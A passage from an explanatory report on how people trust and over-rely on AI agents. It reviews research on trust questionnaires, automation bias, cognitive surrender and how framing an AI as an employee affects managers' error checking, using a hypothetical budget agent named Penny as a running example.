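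The distinction between trust and distrust matters because one average can hide very different attitudes. A new employee who answers 2 to everything, because she has no basis for trust or distrust yet, gets a combined score of 3.7 once the distrust items are reversed. A manager who answers 6 to everything, because she trusts Penny's arithmetic and distrusts its handling of tax, gets 4.3. Both look lukewarm, although the manager knows what to check. However, Scharowski and colleagues acknowledge that people sometimes misread negative statements, which can produce a second factor from wording alone. The AI failures in their study were also blatant, so although the scale distinguished good from bad AI (average trust in the chatbot was 4.6 against 2.0), this does not show that scores would change over one wrong line in forty. Participants also only watched, so they had no chance to rely on the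 AI.

There is also a three-item short form, published by McGrath, Lack and colleagues (2025) in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of such measures, reports that the short form's scores predicted people's intention to rely on an AI. In the sequence Lee and See adopted, intention comes one step before behaviour.

### Competence and moral trust

Malle and Ullman (2023), in *Measuring Human-Robot Trust with the MDMT (Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust)*, started from the many words people use for trustworthy partners. For the current version, 92 people sorted 41 of these terms into any number of groups from two to six. The sorting produced five groups, of which reliable and competent concern performance, and ethical, transparent and benevolent concern morality. The questionnaire has four items for each group, each one to three words long, and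 people rate how well each item describes the agent. They can also answer that an item does not fit, which they do more often for simple robots, especially with the moral items.

Malle and Ullman suggest that the performance items may be enough to measure trust in a self-driving car, but that a robot that uses language may need the moral items too. The same argument applies to Penny. A script that leaves out tax is only faulty, but Penny also tells the manager that the travel line needs a second look, and she may take this as a candid account of everything doubtful in the budget. If Penny's messages became warmer while its tax errors continued, separate scores could show that only moral trust had risen.

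It is less certain whether people judge performance trust and moral trust separately. Ratings on the five subscales often correlate above 0.50, and statistical analyses usually find only two factors. In *Trust regulation in Social Robotics* (2023), moral trust fell significantly after a small robot violated people's trust, but performance trust did not. However, technical problems left only 14 usable participants, and the result for performance was close to significance (p = 0.07), so this is weak evidence that people separate the two. People may also lack the knowledge to answer moral items. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), even participants who had learned how far to rely on an assistant were unsure whether its false claims came from malicious instructions or honest error.

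### Cooperation and the sense of being a team

Trust scales leave out much of what happens in a shared workspace, such as whether an agent keeps its partner informed or can change course. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues, 2026) presents two scales developed to measure this. Both use answers from 1 to 6 and have parallel versions for human partners.

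The Perceived Cooperativity Scale covers a single period of joint work. It draws on joint activity theory, which holds that partners need common ground and must be able to predict and redirect each other. People rate whether the agent made its aims clear, noticed difficulties, knew enough about their goals, responded to guidance, behaved predictably, used information they shared and pointed out what was most important. The Teaming Perception Scale has nine items about the relationship. Three concern the team (we worked toward a goal together), three the person's own part (I supported the agent) and three the agent's part (it supported me). The last two groups each include an item about setting aside one's own goals for the other.

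Attig and colleagues tested the scales on 409 people in three studies. In the first, 94 students played Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players cannot see their own cards and rely on a limited number of hints. Each student played two games with another person, two with a program whose rules came from human play, and two with a program that had learned by playing with the first program. The average ratings were as follows.

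| Partner | Cooperativity | Team items | Own part | Partner's part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 4.1 | 4.7 | 4.5 | 4.4 |
| Rule-based program | 3.7 | 4.4 | 4.7 | 3.9 |
| Learned program | 2.4 | 2.8 | 4.6 | 2.4 |

The learned program did far worse than the person and the rule-based program, as Attig and colleagues had predicted from its opaque style of play. The person's lead over the rule-based program was small on cooperativity and not statistically significant on the overall teaming score. Just before they filled in the questionnaires, players found out whether their partner was human, so some of that lead may reflect their views of machines in general. Those views cannot explain the gap between the two programs.

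In the second study, 182 online participants checked facts in encyclopedia articles with four versions of a chatbot built on GPT-4o mini. One version just helped, one added sources unasked, one simplified the text unasked, and one failed to help. The third study asked 133 electric-car drivers about Tesla's trip planner. The drivers filled in only the cooperativity scale because Attig and colleagues did not think a route planner has enough agency to count as a teammate.

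The cooperativity items mostly fit a single factor, with an average alpha of 0.93. Attig and colleagues dropped one of the original fifteen items, which was about whether the agent recognised that the two partners had different approaches. The remaining fourteen reached a CFI of 0.90 in six of the eight data sets, but only 0.80 for the chatbot that added sources, so the factor structure may depend on the setting.

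The teaming scale is less settled. Three factors fitted better than one in all seven data sets, but in the Hanabi data the two items about setting aside goals tended to form a separate group. That grouping fitted about as well as the planned one, which Attig and colleagues kept because it followed their theory and was easier to interpret. Alpha averaged 0.91 for the items on the team, 0.77 for those on the partner's part and 0.55 for those on the person's own part. As the table shows, people gave themselves nearly the same ratings with every partner. They may see themselves as good teammates, or Hanabi may give them no way to be bad ones.

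Both scales may also reflect a general good or bad impression of the agent. Cooperativity correlated at 0.74 on average with perceived competence, and at 0.63 to 0.83 with the team items. Participants gave all these ratings in one sitting, which tends to inflate such correlations. The sessions were also short, although the teaming scale is meant for relationships that develop over time. Most important for over-reliance, Attig and colleagues have not yet compared the scores with task performance, error rates or how often people override an agent. Penny's manager would probably agree that it pointed out the most important information, because she knows only about the travel line it flagged.

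### How far stated trust predicts reliance

*The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use* (Patton, 2023) collected 25 correlations between people's trust ratings and how often they used or agreed with automation. The average was 0.15, so differences in trust accounted for about 2% of the differences in reliance. Individual results ran from −0.23 to 0.71, but the extremes came from samples of 18 and 6 people. A later version, *The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024), also examined experiments that varied the automation's accuracy. As accuracy improved, trust ratings rose twice as fast as reliance.

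Trust may predict checking better than it predicts acceptance. In the studies that tracked eye movements, Patton found an average correlation of −0.31 between trust and looking at the automation, meaning that people who trusted it more tended to monitor it less. That average comes from only three correlations in two small studies.

Most of this work predates language models, but newer studies find similar gaps between stated trust and reliance. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, ratings mostly tracked reliance, yet people who rated an unhelpful assistant's reliability at 2.5 out of 7 still followed its advice on 61% of the final trials. In *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, reliance rose and fell with the automation's accuracy while stated trust did not change. Participants had to answer before they saw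 the advice, which the researchers suspect affected how they perceived it.

Pooling people from different conditions can even reverse the sign of the correlation between trust and following an AI's advice. *Show me the evidence* (2026), an experiment on fact-checking with AI, found a correlation of 0.43 overall, but a negative correlation within each of the three conditions it compared, from −0.17 to −0.35. This can happen when some versions of a system raise both trust and agreement, while users of the same version who trust it more agree with it slightly less.

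The timing of the trust measure is one of several features of these studies that could keep the correlations low. Researchers often measure trust once, at the end of a session, after people have made their decisions and perhaps discovered errors. A manager who signs on Monday and learns about the tax on Tuesday will report low trust on Wednesday. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) matches trust to behavior more closely, pairing the trust people report after one problem with what they do on the next. It notes that a general disposition to trust had not predicted reliance in earlier work.

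Ceiling effects are another cause. When an agent is as accurate as Penny, nearly all managers will accept nearly all of its lines, so their reliance varies too little for a questionnaire to predict.

Most scales also ask about the agent in general, whereas reliance happens case by case. A single decision depends heavily on the particular quote, the time of day and luck, so it is a noisy measure of anyone's usual behaviour. Statisticians estimate the effect of such noise with

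observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the scale × reliability of the behaviour)

Suppose the true correlation between trust and a manager's usual reliance is 0.5, the trust scale has a reliability of 0.9, and a single decision has a reliability of 0.1 as a measure of reliance. The observed correlation would be 0.5 × √0.09 = 0.15. Averaging over twenty similar decisions would raise the reliability of the reliance measure to about 0.69 and the observed correlation to about 0.39. Noise is therefore a good explanation for weak correlations based on one or two decisions, but a poorer explanation for those from experiments that count reliance over many trials.

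Some of the gap between trust and reliance is probably real. In Patton's own experiments, which included one on identifying hostile ships, the more people's trust in the automation exceeded their confidence in themselves, the more they used it. Measuring trust alone leaves out that self-confidence. Convenience also matters. In the interview study *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students said that AI hallucinated and reasoned poorly, but they relied on it heavily because it was socially easier to approach than a human expert.

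Even if trust correlated perfectly with reliance, it would not predict over-reliance, because a person can rely heavily on right advice, wrong advice or both. To predict over-reliance, trust would have to vary with the quality of each piece of work.

### Why attitudes still matter

A manager can over-rely on Penny only if she uses it, and attitudes help predict whether she will. Samaniego Cho, Hainselin and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Trust and Attitudes In the Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence*, combined 40 studies and found that trust and attitudes predicted people's intention to use AI. Perceived usefulness affected that intention through trust and attitudes. In *Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI* (2025), trust correlated at 0.44 with how often people said they used generative AI, three times Patton's average correlation for reliance. The correlation is probably higher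 because both trust and frequency were self-reported. Frequent use may also build trust, so the correlation does not show which came first. Neither study tracked whether people chose to work with the same agent again, but someone who dislikes working with Penny has an obvious reason to go back to building the budget by hand.

Attitudes also affect people who have no choice about using a system. Patton argues that operators who distrust a system but must depend on it may feel more stress and divert attention from their other tasks to monitor it.

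Finally, people's ratings sometimes reflect knowledge that they don't act on. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, participants who got no feedback relied on good and bad advisers alike, but still distinguished between them to some extent in their ratings. If Penny's managers rate its tax work poorly but keep approving its budgets, the company learns where to look for errors and that the managers' doubts aren't leading them to check.

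## Why people miss and repeat a machine's errors

Managers who doubt Penny's tax work and approve its budgets anyway are doing what many people do with automation. An error usually gets past people in stages. They stop looking closely at work that has usually been right. Checking it properly takes time they want for other things, so they start from the agent's answer instead of forming their own. If they find evidence against that answer, they may give the evidence too little weight. Researchers agree that the early stages are common, but disagree about how often people see the contrary evidence and follow the machine anyway.

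### Attention moves elsewhere

In 1993, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh published the first experimental evidence that complacency makes people worse at catching a machine's failures. Their participants steered a simulated aircraft and managed its fuel while an automated system watched for malfunctions. The system's reliability stayed constant for some participants and switched between high and low for others. After about 20 minutes, people in the constant condition were substantially worse than the others at noticing when the system failed. When monitoring was the only task, people caught the failures very efficiently, and varying the reliability made no difference.

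People could therefore see the failures when they looked. When they had other tasks to do, they checked a system less if its accuracy was steady than if it kept changing, because the changes gave them a reason to look again. An agent at work resembles the constant condition, since its accuracy seldom changes visibly from month to month and its user has other things to do.

Parasuraman and Manzey built a wider account on this work in a 2010 review. In their model, complacency and automation bias overlap because both depend on how people divide their attention between the automation, the raw information behind it and their other tasks. A reliable system and a heavy workload lead a person to check the raw information less often. Usually nothing goes wrong, so she learns that skipping the check was harmless and checks even less. She may also look at the right gauge without taking in what it shows,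 as a driver can look straight at a cyclist and still pull out. Skipping the source files caused Penny's manager no problems with eleven reports, because they were all accurate.

When people rely on a machine also depends on the kind of error it tends to make. Jackson, Sato and colleagues (2026), in *Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors*, gave 68 people an aid that warned of collisions between drones. Some versions tended to miss collisions and others tended to raise false alarms. People acted on more of the aid's alarms when it tended to miss collisions, and accepted its silence more often when it tended to raise false alarms. Both habits make sense, because an aid that seldom raises false alarms is probably right when it warns of a collision, and an aid that warns about nearly everything is probably right when it stays quiet. Trust ratings fell by similar amounts for both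 kinds of error, so a researcher could not tell from the ratings alone which habit a person had developed.

The faulty aids were right only 70% of the time, according to *The Interacting Roles of Attention Allocation and Trust* (Yamani, 2025), a talk in which one of the researchers calls error rates of about 30% unrealistically high. But the same logic applies to a more accurate agent. If Penny had flagged a dozen harmless lines every month, the manager would have had some reason to ignore its warnings and to assume that any line it had not flagged was fine.

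### Missed events and wrong instructions

In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka describes an experiment that she, Mosier and Burdick published in 1999. Eighty students did a simplified flight task on a computer. They kept a marker on a moving target with a joystick, pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed certain points on a map, and pressed other buttons when a gauge entered its red zone. Half of them had an automated aid that announced these events and gave instructions for responding. Of the 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave wrong instructions for another six. Students with the aid knew that it could be wrong and that the map and gauges were always right.

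| Average per student | With the aid | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Missed, of the 6 events the aid did not announce | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong instructions followed, of 6 | 3.92 | None given |
| Correct responses on the 88 events the aid got right | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Correct responses on all 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it did not announce, while students without it missed 3% of the same events. Even a wrong response to these six events counted as noticing them, which probably helps explain the unaided group's low miss rate. Students with the aid also followed 65% of its wrong instructions, although they could have caught each one by glancing at the map or gauges. Nearly a quarter of the students with the aid followed all six wrong instructions.

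The aid still improved performance overall, but students who had it scored almost exactly what it would have scored alone (88). They could have scored close to 100 by using their instruments.

On average, students thought that the aid announced 81% of events when it actually announced 94%, so excessive faith in it does not explain their errors well. But students who said that the aid let them off-load responsibility followed more of its wrong instructions (a correlation of 0.66) and missed more events (0.44).

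A student who followed a wrong instruction might have read the gauge and believed the aid instead, or might never have read the gauge. To find out which was more likely, Skitka gave 70 other students a written scenario based on a 1992 simulator study. In that study, according to *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026), 75% of pilots shut down the wrong engine when an automated checklist told them to, compared with 25% of those who used a traditional checklist. In the written version, a computer recommended shutting down one engine while the gauges pointed to the other. Students made 18 choices, with different stated accuracies for the computer and the gauges. They generally followed the more accurate source and had no overall preference for the computer. Another 69 students, given a scenario about a car, also showed no overall preference.

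Skitka concluded that people repeat a machine's errors because they fail to check, rather than because they discount what they find. The inference is reasonable, but people who read percentages on paper may weigh evidence better than people in the middle of a task. Participants in the engine scenario also split into two groups, one leaning toward the computer and the other toward the gauges, which the average doesn't show.

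### Checking takes effort

If people mostly fail to check, making checks more laborious should lead to more errors. Beck, Eckman and colleagues tested this in *Bias in the Loop* (2025), the annotation experiment with 2,784 people that Bengio and colleagues cite. Participants reviewed ten figures for greenhouse gas emissions that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. Some only had to flag a wrong figure, while others also had to correct it. The extra step led people to accept more wrong figures. Some may have suspected that a figure was wrong but decided it was probably fine, which saved them the work of correcting it.

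Skipping a check is sometimes sensible. A check is worth making when

probability of an error × chance of catching it × cost of the error > cost of the check

Suppose Penny gets one line in forty wrong, the manager would catch nine in ten of those errors, and checking a line takes five minutes of the manager's time, worth £3. If an error in a line would cost £12,000, checking it is worth £270 on average. If an error would cost £50, checking is worth only £1.13, so she should skip it. But every check costs her £3 and only about one in 44 finds an error, so she learns to skip checking even the lines where an error would cost £12,000.

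People can use a language model to avoid the effort of thinking as well as looking. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) call it "cognitive surrender" when someone adopts an AI's answer as their own with hardly any scrutiny. They distinguish this from cognitive offloading, in which a person hands over one step, such as a sum, and keeps reasoning about the rest. Psychologists often divide thought into fast intuition (System 1) and slow deliberation (System 2). Shaw and Nave add a System 3, reasoning done by an AI, which can support the other two or replace them.

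In the first experiment, 359 people answered seven questions that each had a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known question of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs $1 more than the ball, and the task is to find the price of the ball. Many people think of 10 cents, but the answer is 5 cents. Two-thirds of the participants could consult a chatbot built on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made it give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, at random.

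People without the chatbot got 45.8% of the questions right. People with access to it got 71.0% right when its answer was right and 31.5% when its answer was wrong. They consulted it on just over half of the questions and, when they did, followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. Access also raised average confidence from 65% to 77%.

The figure of 79.8% overstates how much the chatbot misled people, because its wrong answers were the ones people tend to give anyway. The fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure. If the chatbot made a difference only when people consulted it, its wrong answers lowered accuracy by about 27 percentage points on the questions where they did. The experiment did not record people's first answers, so some who seem to have surrendered to the chatbot may already have agreed with it.

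### The machine's answer becomes the starting point

People who do check may still start from the machine's answer and look for reasons to believe it. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, studied people who judged answers from GPT-4 and knew it was usually, but not always, right. In one study, participants read long answers and could research them online, and afterward they were more confident in the answers, including the wrong ones. This happened whether they only searched on their own or also had guidance from GPT-4 on how to check its claims.

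In another study, 192 people discussed difficult questions with the model, which got 75% of them right on its own. Half the people first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. Reading these made people more accurate on the questions the model got wrong, but not more accurate overall, possibly because it also made them doubt some right answers.

Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people working with a language model did better than either did alone. On factual questions, participants who had more than one exchange with the model were less likely to be right. People probably talk longer about questions they find hard, so this does not prove that the conversation misled them. But it does not support the idea that questioning a model is a good way to catch its errors. When Penny's manager asked about travel, the clear answer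 came from the same source as the budget.

A suggestion can also influence how specialists read an image. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

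Language models can mislead doctors in a similar way. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three cases. About 70% of participants consulted the model, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Doctors given error-free advice averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those given partly wrong advice. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7).

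The trial had no group without AI, so the 14-point difference includes both the effect of bad advice and the loss of good advice. Dratsch's comparison between right and wrong suggestions has the same limitation. The fall in Shaw and Nave's experiment is smaller partly because they compared wrong advice with no advice.

### Seeing the evidence and following the machine anyway

Two experiments that Jovchevski and colleagues discuss suggest that people sometimes discount evidence they have already considered. Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, with and without an AI. In 67 of the 560 estimates made with the AI, the experts replaced their own assessment with the AI's conflicting recommendation. The switch improved 29 estimates and made 38 worse, so about 7% of all assisted estimates went from right to wrong.

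The other experiment, by Klingbeil and colleagues, was a game in which players saw a partner's record and then decided whether to cooperate. Among players who had judged their partner very likely to betray them, 6% cooperated without advice, and 44% did when advice labelled as coming from an AI encouraged it. The same encouragement from a human expert had no significant effect. The players knew little about their partners, so they may have taken the AI label to mean that the advice drew on better information. The pathologists, who had the sample in front of them, changed their minds much less often.

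Skitka's explanation therefore seems right for many errors but not all. Parasuraman and Manzey also found little evidence on whether people who follow wrong instructions weigh the available information badly or fail to take it in.

### What makes these errors more or less common

In the 1993 experiments, complacency appeared only when people had several tasks to do. A later review by Lyell and Coiera found automation bias in single tasks too, such as looking for cancer in scans. The two results are compatible if competing tasks are only one reason people don't check. Watching a gauge for a failure takes little thought, but verifying a diagnosis can be hard even for someone with nothing else to do. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that people defer more as an AI's output becomes harder to verify. Jovchevski and colleagues cite an experiment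 with 120 medical students in which wrong advice from prescribing software increased errors even in the simpler scenarios. Omission errors rose by 33.3% and commission errors by 65.8%, compared with no software.

Time pressure makes people's work worse, but it does not clearly make them more deferential. Among the pathologists, the number of harmful switches stayed about the same under time pressure, but the resulting errors were larger. In a second experiment, with 485 people, Shaw and Nave tested a limit of 30 seconds per question. The limit reduced unaided accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6%, but people who consulted the chatbot followed its wrong answers at similar rates with the limit (72.3%) and without it (74.6%).

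Experience gave the radiologists some protection, but even the most experienced misread more than half of the mammograms when the suggestion was wrong. In contrast, a 1998 study by Mosier and colleagues found that more experienced pilots were more likely to miss problems that the automation had not flagged. Skill in reading an image helps a person recognise a bad suggestion, but it doesn't help her notice a problem on a display she has stopped watching. A second person may not help either. Skitka compared 48 students working alone on the flight task with 48 pairs, and the pairs made about as many errors of both kinds.

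The effect of accountability depends on what people are accountable for. In a study by Skitka and colleagues in 2000, people made fewer omission and commission errors when they were accountable for their accuracy or overall performance, but not when they were accountable only for steering. Accountability can also lead people to use a machine they doubt. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a survey in which Canadian judges and lawyers preferred to use risk-assessment software because it reduced their own professional risk, even though many of them did not consider it particularly reliable.

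Results on paying for accuracy are mixed. Bonuses had no consistent effect in the emissions task. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, with 450 people, one group earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer and learned immediately whether they had been right. They rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% in the control group. The feedback may explain more of this difference than the money, because it showed people when the chatbot had misled them. The incentives and feedback also raised unaided accuracy, from 42.4% to 64.2%. Accuracy on questions where the chatbot was wrong rose less, from 30.7% to 45.5%, so there is no sign that a wrong chatbot did less damage relative to working alone.

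Findings also differ on whether people who are sceptical of AI catch more of its errors. Beck and colleagues surveyed participants' attitudes toward AI a week before the task. These attitudes predicted performance better than demographic characteristics did, and sceptics detected more errors. In Shaw and Nave's first two experiments, people who trusted AI more were more likely to follow the chatbot when it was wrong. But in the older experiment that Lee and See cite, people who scored high on a complacency questionnaire caught more failures. Participants in that experiment were monitoring automation, and a sceptic who reads a suspicious figure more carefully may be no better at watching a display.

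### What is wrong with following a machine that is usually right?

Students with the flight aid did better overall than students without it. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people with the chatbot scored an average of about 51% across its right and wrong answers, compared with 46% for people without it. If following a machine improves results on average, following it isn't obviously a mistake. Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to a statistically better system can be the best policy.

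Jovchevski and colleagues agree that deference can be rational when a system clearly outperforms people and they cannot check it, or checking would take unreasonably long. They object to two forms of automation bias. In the weak form, a person follows the machine without consulting accessible evidence against it. In the strong form, the person considers that evidence and follows the machine anyway. Penny's manager showed the weak form when she signed without opening the venue quote. It would have been the strong form if she had opened the quote, read that the price excluded tax, and kept the £60,000 figure because Penny is usually right.

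They regard weak bias as a form of negligence, which can be a moral failure when the stakes are high. This judgement depends on whether the evidence was accessible, meaning that someone with the expertise her role requires could recognise it as contradictory with a proper but not unreasonable effort. Nine supplier quotes meet this standard. An analyst who has a few seconds to approve each of several hundred recommendations does not have accessible evidence, and the fault lies with whoever set up the work.

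Strong bias is harder to condemn, because people who doubt their own judgement may have good reason to prefer the machine's. Jovchevski and colleagues respond with the example of a loan officer who thinks an applicant with an irregular income is probably creditworthy, but isn't confident. An AI gives the applicant a high-risk score. The officer knows its training data contained too few such applicants, but defers to it because it has usually been accurate. His low confidence doesn't excuse him, because he had a specific reason to distrust this score.

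The example is persuasive, but it fits poorly with another part of their argument, where they identify overtrust by whether decisions turned out right. They count the pathologists' 38 harmful switches as strong bias and the 29 helpful ones as good use of the system, although the experts may have reasoned the same way in all 67 cases. Guo and colleagues' objection to the standard definition of over-reliance applies here too. A fair judgement has to be based on what people knew when they decided, as it is for the loan officer.

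Jovchevski and colleagues also argue that strong bias compromises a person's autonomy. A radiologist who recognises signs of cancer but discharges the patient because a system classified the growth as benign acts against her own belief. They concede that this does not cover someone who is unsure and sincerely believes that the system judges better. They ask instead whether that person's trust responds to evidence. One error need not change it, but someone whose trust stays the same after many errors may no longer be exercising her capacity to revise her beliefs. They place part of the blame on organisations that make staff justify every departure from a system's recommendation, because those staff may gradually stop seeing themselves as entitled to judge.

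Jovchevski and colleagues argue on moral grounds that when a decision affects someone's life or welfare, a human should be able to justify it with reasons about that person's case. A doctor who can say only that the system is usually right has given a reason about the system rather than the patient, and has not exercised the judgement for which the hospital kept her in the process. They consider an error that comes from such deference more troubling than the same error by a fully autonomous system.

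The main objection to this view is that independent judgement can lead to deaths as well as protect dignity. If doctors who overrule a system are wrong more often than the system, many patients would presumably prefer them to defer to it. Jovchevski and colleagues can reply that they require critical reflection, not disagreement, so a doctor may follow the system once she has considered why it might be wrong about this patient. This reflection takes little time for a single scan, but the time adds up when a doctor has a thousand to review.

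But people can often improve on the machine without having better judgment. To catch the errors, the students in the flight task only had to read gauges that were always right, and Penny's manager only had to open the quote.

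## How names, job titles and a human-like manner change checking

The name and job title the company gives Penny, its AI agent, may affect whether the manager opens the venue quote to check the budget. If she had built the budget herself in a spreadsheet, the mistake would obviously be hers. A draft from "Penny, budget analyst" looks more like a colleague's work that she is just approving.

Reeves and Nass gave the classic account of why a name could matter. In *The Media Equation* (1996), they argued that people automatically apply social rules to computers, even though they know that computers are not people. In one of their experiments, people rated a computer they had just worked with more kindly when they answered on that same computer than when they answered on another one, much as people soften criticism they deliver in person.

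A manager who applies social rules to Penny might check the agent's work less well for two reasons. She might trust Penny more, because she credits the agent with a colleague's competence and good faith, or she might feel less responsible for the work, because colleagues answer for their own mistakes. Either way she would find fewer errors, but the two explanations predict different behaviour when she is unsure. If she trusts Penny more, she should see less need for a second opinion, whereas if she feels less responsible, she may ask for second opinions more often, since that hands the problem to someone else.

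### The organisation-chart experiment

The most direct evidence on job titles comes from Emma Wiles of Boston University and three researchers at the Boston Consulting Group (BCG). According to The Star's *We’re only starting to grasp the pitfalls of using AI at work* (2026), Wiles became interested in the subject after hearing two human resources executives tell a conference that companies could get more done by giving AI agents the status of staff.

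Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, first surveyed 1,261 managers, directors and executives in human resources and finance. 31% said their leadership presents AI as an employee or teammate, and 23% said AI agents appear on their company's organisation or workflow chart. Agents on charts were most common in large firms and in technology and finance. The sample came from a professional network and leaned toward senior people, so these percentages may not hold for companies in general.

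About a week later, 857 of the managers came back for an experiment, and the researchers excluded 44 who failed an attention check, leaving 813. Each had 20 minutes to review up to five documents with planted errors. Finance managers reviewed budgets, and human resources managers reviewed job descriptions. In one budget, according to State of Brand's *New Data Proves Your 'AI Employee' Is Destroying Trust* (2026), the text stated that a contract would cut costs, but the attached spreadsheet showed expenses rising. One job description for an entry-level post required more than ten years' experience.

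Participants in the same field all saw the same documents, but the researchers randomly gave each person one of three accounts of where the documents came from. One group read that they had drafted the documents with an AI tool they had recently started using. Another read that the drafts came from ALEX-3, an AI employee that had reported to them for six months and appeared on their department's organisation chart. The third group read much the same description, but of a human employee named Alex.

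These stories differ in more than the label. Managers in the tool group had produced the drafts themselves with new software, while those in the AI employee group received them from an agent that had been on the team for six months. People may check new software more carefully than an assistant they have had for months, whatever its title. The experiment therefore tests the combined effect of the name, the job, the place on the org chart and the length of service.

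### Scoring the reviews

Managers flagged whatever looked wrong, and Wiles and colleagues scored the flags using F1. This measure combines recall (the share of planted errors that a manager flagged) with precision (the share of the manager's flags that marked real errors).

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose eight of Penny's forty lines are wrong, and the manager flags four lines, three of them correctly. The manager's precision is 0.75, her recall is 0.375 and her F1 is 0.50. Flagging all forty lines would lower her F1 to 0.33, because her recall would rise to 1 but her precision would fall to 0.2. Wiles and colleagues gave no F1 score to anyone who flagged nothing, so the measure leaves out the most careless review possible. The F1 results cover 713 managers, because the other 100 submitted no reviewed documents. What managers were told about the source did not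 significantly change how many failed to submit.

Managers could also ask for someone else to review the documents again. When this cost nothing, 98% of the comparison group asked for it, so the answer revealed very little. The researchers therefore repeated the question with reward tickets at stake. A manager who asked for another review gained three tickets if she had caught fewer than half of the errors, and lost three if she had caught more than half. If she didn't ask, she kept the tickets she had. If p is the probability that she caught fewer than half, asking changes her tickets by an average of

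3p − 3 × (1 − p) = 6p − 3

She should therefore ask whenever she thinks there is a more than 50% chance that she missed most of the errors. Finally, managers divided 100 points of accountability for the documents among themselves, their team, their organisation's leadership and the AI system.

### What the label changed

In the full sample, calling the source an AI employee had no significant effect on any of the main outcomes. It did have effects among managers whose companies already list AI agents on their organizational charts.

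| Outcome | All managers: AI tool | Change with AI employee | Agents on the chart: AI tool | Change with AI employee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.48 | −0.004 | 0.44 | −0.069 |
| Recall | 0.41 | −0.004 | 0.37 | −0.071 |
| Precision | 0.70 | −0.026 | 0.70 | −0.077 |
| Asked for review with tickets at stake | 46% | +3 points | 50% | +22 points |
| Accountability assigned to self | 59% | −2 points | 51% | −9 points |
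| Accountability assigned to the AI system | 14% | +3 points | 19% | +8 points |

Most readers will have seen a simpler version of this result. Three members of the team and another colleague wrote about it in *Harvard Business Review*. BCG's *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026) summarises their article as showing that managers found 18% fewer errors when AI was framed as an employee. O'Donnell (2026) repeats the figure in *AI agents are not your "coworkers"*, a piece for MIT Technology Review. Neither BCG's summary nor O'Donnell's piece mentions the subgroup.

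An 18% drop in errors caught is very unlikely among managers in general, because the 95% confidence interval for the full sample runs from about 10% fewer errors caught to about 9% more. The figure is reasonable for the subgroup, where the share of errors caught fell from 0.37 to 0.30, or about 19%. The draft paper's figure of 16% is the fall in F1, which also counts false alarms.

### Testing the subgroup result

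If the subgroup made up 23% of the 713 scored managers, as it did in the survey, only about 55 of its members read each story. To show that the chart matters, the label's effect also has to differ between companies with and without agents on the chart. For F1, that difference is −0.084, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.16 to −0.01. For review requests, it is 25 percentage points, with an interval from about 8 to 42. The intervals for both shifts in accountability include zero, so those results are the least certain.

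Researchers who test several outcomes in several subgroups will sometimes find an effect by chance. The team registered its plans in advance, and the registration, *AI Framing and Review Behavior* (Bedard, 2026), lists five kinds of primary outcome. It also shows that the researchers balanced the three groups by field, how often people review others' work and how often they use AI, but not by whether their company has agents on its org chart. The detailed analysis plan isn't public. In *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, a blog post about a later version of the paper, Heil (2026) notes that the split by org chart was not the primary one the team had registered. A simple correction for five outcomes lowers the usual significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.01. The increase in review requests would meet that threshold (p is about 0.004), but the drop in F1 would not (p is about 0.03).

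Wiles and colleagues checked whether having agents on the company's chart was a proxy for another factor. They split the managers by daily AI use, by whether they worked in the technology industry and by company size, and none of these splits produced the same pattern. This makes chance or a hidden cause less likely but can't rule them out, because the researchers didn't randomly assign companies to put agents on their charts.

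Managers who reported agents on the chart were more likely to say that their company presents AI as a teammate (51% against 24%), but also that it presents AI as a tool (76% against 56%) and discourages AI use (18% against 9%). Large companies probably do send mixed messages, but some of these managers may also agree with survey statements more readily than others do, and such people might also respond more to a story about ALEX-3.

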